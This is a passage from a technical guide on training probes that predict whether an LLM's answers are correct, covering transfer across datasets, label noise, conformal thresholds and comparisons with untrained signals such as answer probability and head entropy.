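3. Measure how well each source probe's scores correlate with the target probe's on the target's held-out answers.
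4. Train a pooled probe without the target and another of the same size with it.
5. Compare the pooled score without the target with the score that the shared-plus-specific model predicts.

The prediction in the last step needs only AUROCs. If $A_1$ is the average single-source score and $A_c$ is the ceiling, the cosine between two datasets' directions is about

$$c = \frac{\Phi^{-1}(A_1)}{\Phi^{-1}(A_c)}$$

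and the predicted score with $K$ sources is

$$A_K = \Phi\!\left(c\,\sqrt{\frac{K}{1+(K-1)c}}\;\Phi^{-1}(A_c)\right)$$

As $K$ grows, the cosine between the pooled direction and the target's approaches $\sqrt{c}$.

For example, if single sources average 0.60 and the ceiling is 0.80, then $c$ is 0.30. The model predicts 0.64 with four sources, 0.66 with eight, and no more than 0.68 however many are added. If four sources give 0.74, at least one of them is probably closely related to the target. If they give 0.60, the pool may be poorly balanced, or one source's direction may point the wrong way. No one seems to have tested this prediction on correctness probes, so missing it by 0.01 or 0.02 means little.

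On Qwen2 7B, Cho and colleagues' TruthfulQA probe averaged 0.660 on the three targets, where the ceiling was 0.934. If all sources were as distant from the targets as TruthfulQA, a probe trained on an unlimited number of them would reach only about 0.78. The probe trained on three sources scored 0.905. The 0.78 estimate comes from a model too simple to be exact, but the gap between it and 0.905 is large enough to suggest that the added datasets were more closely related to the targets than TruthfulQA was, and that most of the gain didn't come from having three sources instead of one.

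## What to do when more datasets stop helping

When adding source datasets no longer improves a pooled probe, the next step depends mainly on the ceiling, the score of a probe trained on the target itself. These invented AUROCs show the three cases:

| Ceiling | Pooled score | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.83 | The pool has nearly all the target needs | Stop collecting datasets |
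| 0.85 | 0.66 | The pool lacks the target's direction | Label answers from the target |
| 0.64 | 0.61 | The hidden states carry little signal, or the grades are poor | Check the grades, prompt and layer |

A low ceiling means even a probe with the right training data does badly, so more sources can't help much. If the ceiling is high, the gap between it and the pooled score shows whether the sources lack something the probe needs for the target.

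To measure the ceiling, a builder needs labelled answers from the target. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, an AUROC has a standard error of about 0.03, so the builder can tell 0.66 from 0.85 but not 0.83 from 0.85. A probe trained on so few answers may also score lower than one trained on more. A low ceiling is therefore convincing only if adding labels no longer raises it.

### Checking a low ceiling

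Grading errors lower the measured AUROC even when the probe is good. Suppose a share $e$ of the answers marked correct are really wrong, the same share of those marked incorrect are really right, and the errors are random. Then

$$A_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (1-2e)(A_{\text{true}} - 0.5)$$

If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, a true AUROC of 0.85 appears as 0.78. A measured ceiling of 0.64 would correspond to a true AUROC of only 0.675, so random errors at that rate can't explain the low ceiling. Label errors in the training data can also make the probe itself worse.

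Systematic disagreement between graders can do more damage, as Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) found in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*. They scored probes by the prediction–rejection ratio, which measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as the least certain ones are discarded. A perfect score is 1, and random rejection scores 0. They tested two probes on long answers graded by AlignScore, an automatic check of factual consistency. The probe trained on AlignScore grades scored 0.39, and the probe trained on a language model's grades scored −0.08. Someone who saw only the second score might conclude that the hidden states contain no information about correctness. Grading a sample by hand would show which automatic grader to trust.

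The prompt can also limit how well a probe performs. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts that asked for a direct answer with prompts that also asked for a one-sentence explanation. On two multiple-choice datasets, probes generally did worse with the explanation, although the models' accuracy did not fall.

### Labelling answers from the target

If the ceiling is high and the pooled score is far below it, the most direct remedy is to label some of the target's answers, because only they contain the part of the target's direction that no source shares.

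The shared-plus-specific model in the previous section gives a sense of how much a few target labels are worth. With $d$ directions of variation, a distance of $\Delta$ between right and wrong answers, and a specific part of relative size $v$, a difference-of-means probe trained only on the target matches a pool of unlimited unrelated datasets once it has about

$$\frac{4d}{v\Delta^2}$$

labels. With a ceiling of 0.85 and $d$ = 50, that is 93 labels if the two parts are equally large ($v$ = 1). It is only about 10 if the specific part dominates ($v$ = 9), and about 370 if the shared part does ($v$ = 0.25).

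Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAGScope*, measured this kind of recovery on six sources of hallucination data. Their detector is a logistic regression on features of the text, such as how many of the answer's words appear in the supplied passage. Trained on five sources and tested on the sixth, it had an average AUROC of 0.466. Detectors trained only on the target scored:

| Target labels | Mean AUROC |
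|---|---|
| 25 | 0.639 |
| 50 | 0.665 |
| 100 | 0.675 |
| 200 | 0.685 |

On one source, the transferred detector scored 0.218, so it mostly ranked answers in the wrong order. A few labeled examples from the target dataset are enough to reveal such a reversal, but adding unrelated sources might never correct it.

A probe on hidden states has thousands of inputs and may need more labels than a detector with about a dozen text features. Srey and colleagues found that probes on Qwen3 8B became useful at about 128–256 labels and improved modestly after that. Armstrong and colleagues saw no improvement from doubling their 50 multiple-choice questions to 100, but each question supplied several labeled answers, one right and the rest wrong. About 200 labeled target answers is a reasonable first batch. The builder can use cross-validation to choose between training on them alone and adding them to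 the pool with extra weight.

### Changing the classifier or its inputs

A more complex classifier is less promising. Azizian and colleagues tried a mixture of 16 small neural networks, with a gating layer that used the hidden state to choose which networks should classify each answer. In principle, such a mixture can learn a different correctness rule for each kind of question. But when they trained it on six datasets and tested it on the seventh, it did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six. It stayed below the ceiling even when they used the seventh dataset's labels to choose its settings.

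The gate can only select among rules learned from the source datasets. If a new task's hidden states form a separate cluster, as they did for most of these datasets, the training data provides no basis for selecting a rule or for telling whether any of them fits.

Other comparisons of classifiers have produced conflicting results. Srey and colleagues found that more flexible probes generally transferred worse than linear ones, while Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes could be substantially less robust than small neural networks, depending on how they were trained. Neither result suggests that a larger classifier will reliably close the gap.

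Changing the probe's input takes little work and may help more. In Stacey and colleagues' tests, averaging the hidden states over all the answer's tokens, instead of using only the last token, raised the score on new data from 0.20 to 0.27 and hardly changed it on familiar data (0.58 against 0.57). Using a middle layer instead of the last one raised the score on new data from 0.06 to 0.27. Azizian and colleagues used single tokens from the last layer and from three quarters of the way through the model, so their pooled probes might have transferred better with different inputs.

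### Setting a cautious threshold

If the ranking is imperfect but still useful, a stricter threshold can limit how many wrong answers the probe accepts. Conformal prediction is a way to choose that threshold from a calibration set, which is graded data kept out of training. To accept at most a share $\alpha$ of wrong answers, the builder sorts the scores of the $n$ wrong answers in the calibration set and sets the threshold at the score in position

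$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

counting from the lowest. The probe accepts only answers that score above it.

Suppose nine wrong answers score −2.1, −1.6, −1.2, −0.8, −0.5, −0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.4, and the limit is 30%. Then $k$ is 7, so the threshold is the seventh-lowest score, 0.3. A new wrong answer from the same source is equally likely to fall in any of the ten positions around these nine scores. Three of those positions are above the threshold, so the chance of accepting it is 30%.

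This reasoning requires exchangeability, meaning that the new wrong answer could have swapped places with any of the calibration answers without changing the probabilities. *ConformalGuard* (2026) notes that the guarantee needs no other assumption about the data but doesn't imply better ranking or protection against arbitrary changes in the data. If wrong answers on a new task scored one point higher, five of the nine in the example would pass the threshold instead of two.

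Azizian and colleagues tested conformal thresholds on their six-dataset probes, with a limit of 0.3 on the share of wrong answers accepted:

| Threshold | Wrong answers accepted, mean | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile | Right answers accepted, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Standard conformal | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Multi-task conformal | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

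The standard method improved both averages. For a single probe and target, changing the threshold moves both rates in the same direction, so the method must have tightened some thresholds and loosened others. It met the limit on average, but in a fifth of cases the probe still accepted at least 47% of the wrong answers.

The multi-task method comes from *PAC Prediction Sets for Meta-Learning* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2022). It finds a threshold for each calibration task, then chooses one cautious enough for most of those tasks. This kept the error rate low but rejected three quarters of the right answers. If the model is right half the time, the averages in the table imply that 73% of accepted answers would be right, compared with 69% for the standard method and 60% for the default threshold. The multi-task method therefore gains four percentage points over the standard method but accepts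 fewer than half as many right answers.

Park and colleagues' guarantee assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks. Azizian and colleagues had only six source datasets, so they split them into pieces of 1,000 examples and treated each piece as a task. Pieces of one dataset resemble each other much more than they resemble a new dataset, so splitting datasets provides little information about how thresholds vary between tasks.

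A guarantee across tasks can need more datasets than a good ranking does. Suppose the builder knows the exact threshold that each of $N$ independent tasks needs and uses the strictest. The chance that this threshold is too lenient for more than 10% of new tasks is at most $0.9^N$, so getting that chance below 10% takes 22 tasks.

Guarantees also weakened on new tasks in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), which uses probes to predict when robots will fail. A method that always set a threshold met its false-positive limit in 57–71% of runs on familiar tasks and at most 21% on new ones. Another method set a threshold only when the calibration data could support one. When it set one, it met the limit in every run on familiar tasks and in 40–86% of runs on new ones.

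*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new domain. This improved coverage on MMLU, meaning the method's sets of candidate answers contained the right one more often. Reweighting can help if the new questions are a different mix of familiar kinds, but it doesn't change the probe's ranking.

Calibrating on the target's own wrong answers restores the guarantee, though the actual rate still varies between calibration sets. With a limit of 0.3, the rate's standard deviation is about 0.14 with nine wrong answers and 0.05 with 99. Calibration only sets the threshold and doesn't improve the probe's ranking of answers, so if the ranking is poor, a strict limit may still mean rejecting most right answers.

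### Comparing the probe with signals that need no training

Some signals predict correctness without any labels, and a pooled probe isn't worth its cost if it does no better. The simplest is the probability the model gave to its own answer, found by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Stacey and colleagues compared this with a small neural network on middle-layer hidden states, always trained on 1,800 examples. The prediction–rejection ratios, averaged over three datasets with short answers, were:

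| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| The target's own | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Several other datasets, some from the same task | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| One other dataset from the same task | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Several datasets from a different task | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| One dataset from a different task | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| None (answer probability) | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Using several datasets from a different task instead of one raised the score by 0.03 for Llama and 0.09 for Gemma, without adding training data. But none of the transferred probes in the table scored nearly as well as the answer probability. On long answers, the answer probability was no better than random rejection, and no transferred probe scored above 0.12.

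Answer probability also misses confident mistakes, which Cho and colleagues describe as a particular problem on TruthfulQA. A pooled probe might therefore help catch those errors even if its overall score is similar to that of answer probability.

Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, used the model's attention instead. Each attention head distributes weights $p_j$, which add up to 1, over the preceding tokens. Their measure of how widely a head spreads its attention is

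$$1 - \sum_j p_j^2$$

The measure is 0 if all the attention weight is on one token and 0.75 if it is spread equally over four. It is averaged over tokens and heads, and answers with a higher average are expected to be wrong more often. The proposed reason is that training has settled the attention patterns behind well-learned facts, while further training can more easily change widely spread attention.

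This measure, called head entropy, had an average AUROC of 0.736 across five models and five datasets, with no training. The paper is inconsistent about how well a hidden-state probe transfers across domains. Its summary gives an AUROC of 0.739, but its detailed results give only 0.62 and list about 0.74 for a transferred probe on head entropy. The 0.62 figure is more plausible, since the paper also reports that hidden-state probes lost about 0.30 from an in-domain score of 0.868. Either way, the transferred hidden-state probe was not meaningfully better than the untrained measure.

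The best untrained signal depends on the model, so a builder should try more than one as a baseline. Head entropy scored 0.80–0.82 on three Qwen3 models but only 0.536 on Llama 3.1 8B. Token entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty about each next token, scored 0.723 on Llama and 0.58–0.63 on the Qwen3 models.

Srey and colleagues found a smaller gap between probes and untrained signals when they trained the probes on seven pooled benchmarks and tested them on factual claims from longer texts. The best of each performed about equally overall. The pooled probes were among the strongest methods for Qwen3 8B, but untrained signals were often as good or better for Gemma and Llama. Some untrained methods needed five sampled answers per question, while the probes needed one.

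### Combining the probe with those signals

Untrained signals can also be extra inputs to a probe. Ha and Vo (2025), in *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, call them data-agnostic features because they are less tied to a particular dataset. They added four or five numbers, based on answer probabilities and entropy, to the 4,096 numbers in a middle-layer hidden state. They tested random forests on the answers of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, training on one or two datasets and testing on another. Averaging their AUROCs over both models and six target datasets gives:

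| Inputs | One source | Two sources |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.630 | 0.675 |
| Hidden states and data-agnostic features | 0.662 | 0.709 |

The AUROC ceiling for hidden states alone was 0.79. The added features raised the AUROC in 32 of 36 transfers, by an average of 0.05 for short answers and 0.015 for multiple-choice questions. They helped nearly as much as a second source and need no extra labels. With hidden states alone, two sources averaged 0.674, which was higher than the average single source but the same as the better of the two.

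The four failures all occurred with Llama 2, in transfers to or from SWAG, a dataset about completing everyday scenes. When trained on SWAG, the random forest gave more weight to the hidden states than to the added features. A probe can therefore underweight a signal that transfers well if another signal works better on its training data.

Stacey and colleagues avoid this by setting the balance separately for each answer. They measure how far the answer's hidden state is from the training data and rely more on answer probability as the distance grows. On short answers, the combination scored 0.66–0.67 on familiar data and 0.57–0.64 on new data, where the probe alone scored 0.11–0.46. The combination did badly on long answers, for which answer probability is a poor fallback.

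Before deploying a pooled probe, the builder should compare it with the best untrained signal on the same target answers. Resampling those answers many times and recomputing the difference in AUROC each time shows whether the probe's advantage is larger than the noise. If there are no target labels, the best substitute is the same comparison on left-out datasets from different tasks. In *RAGScope*, that comparison would have ruled out the pooled detector, which averaged 0.466 on left-out sources, while the share of the answer's words missing from the passage scored 0.644.
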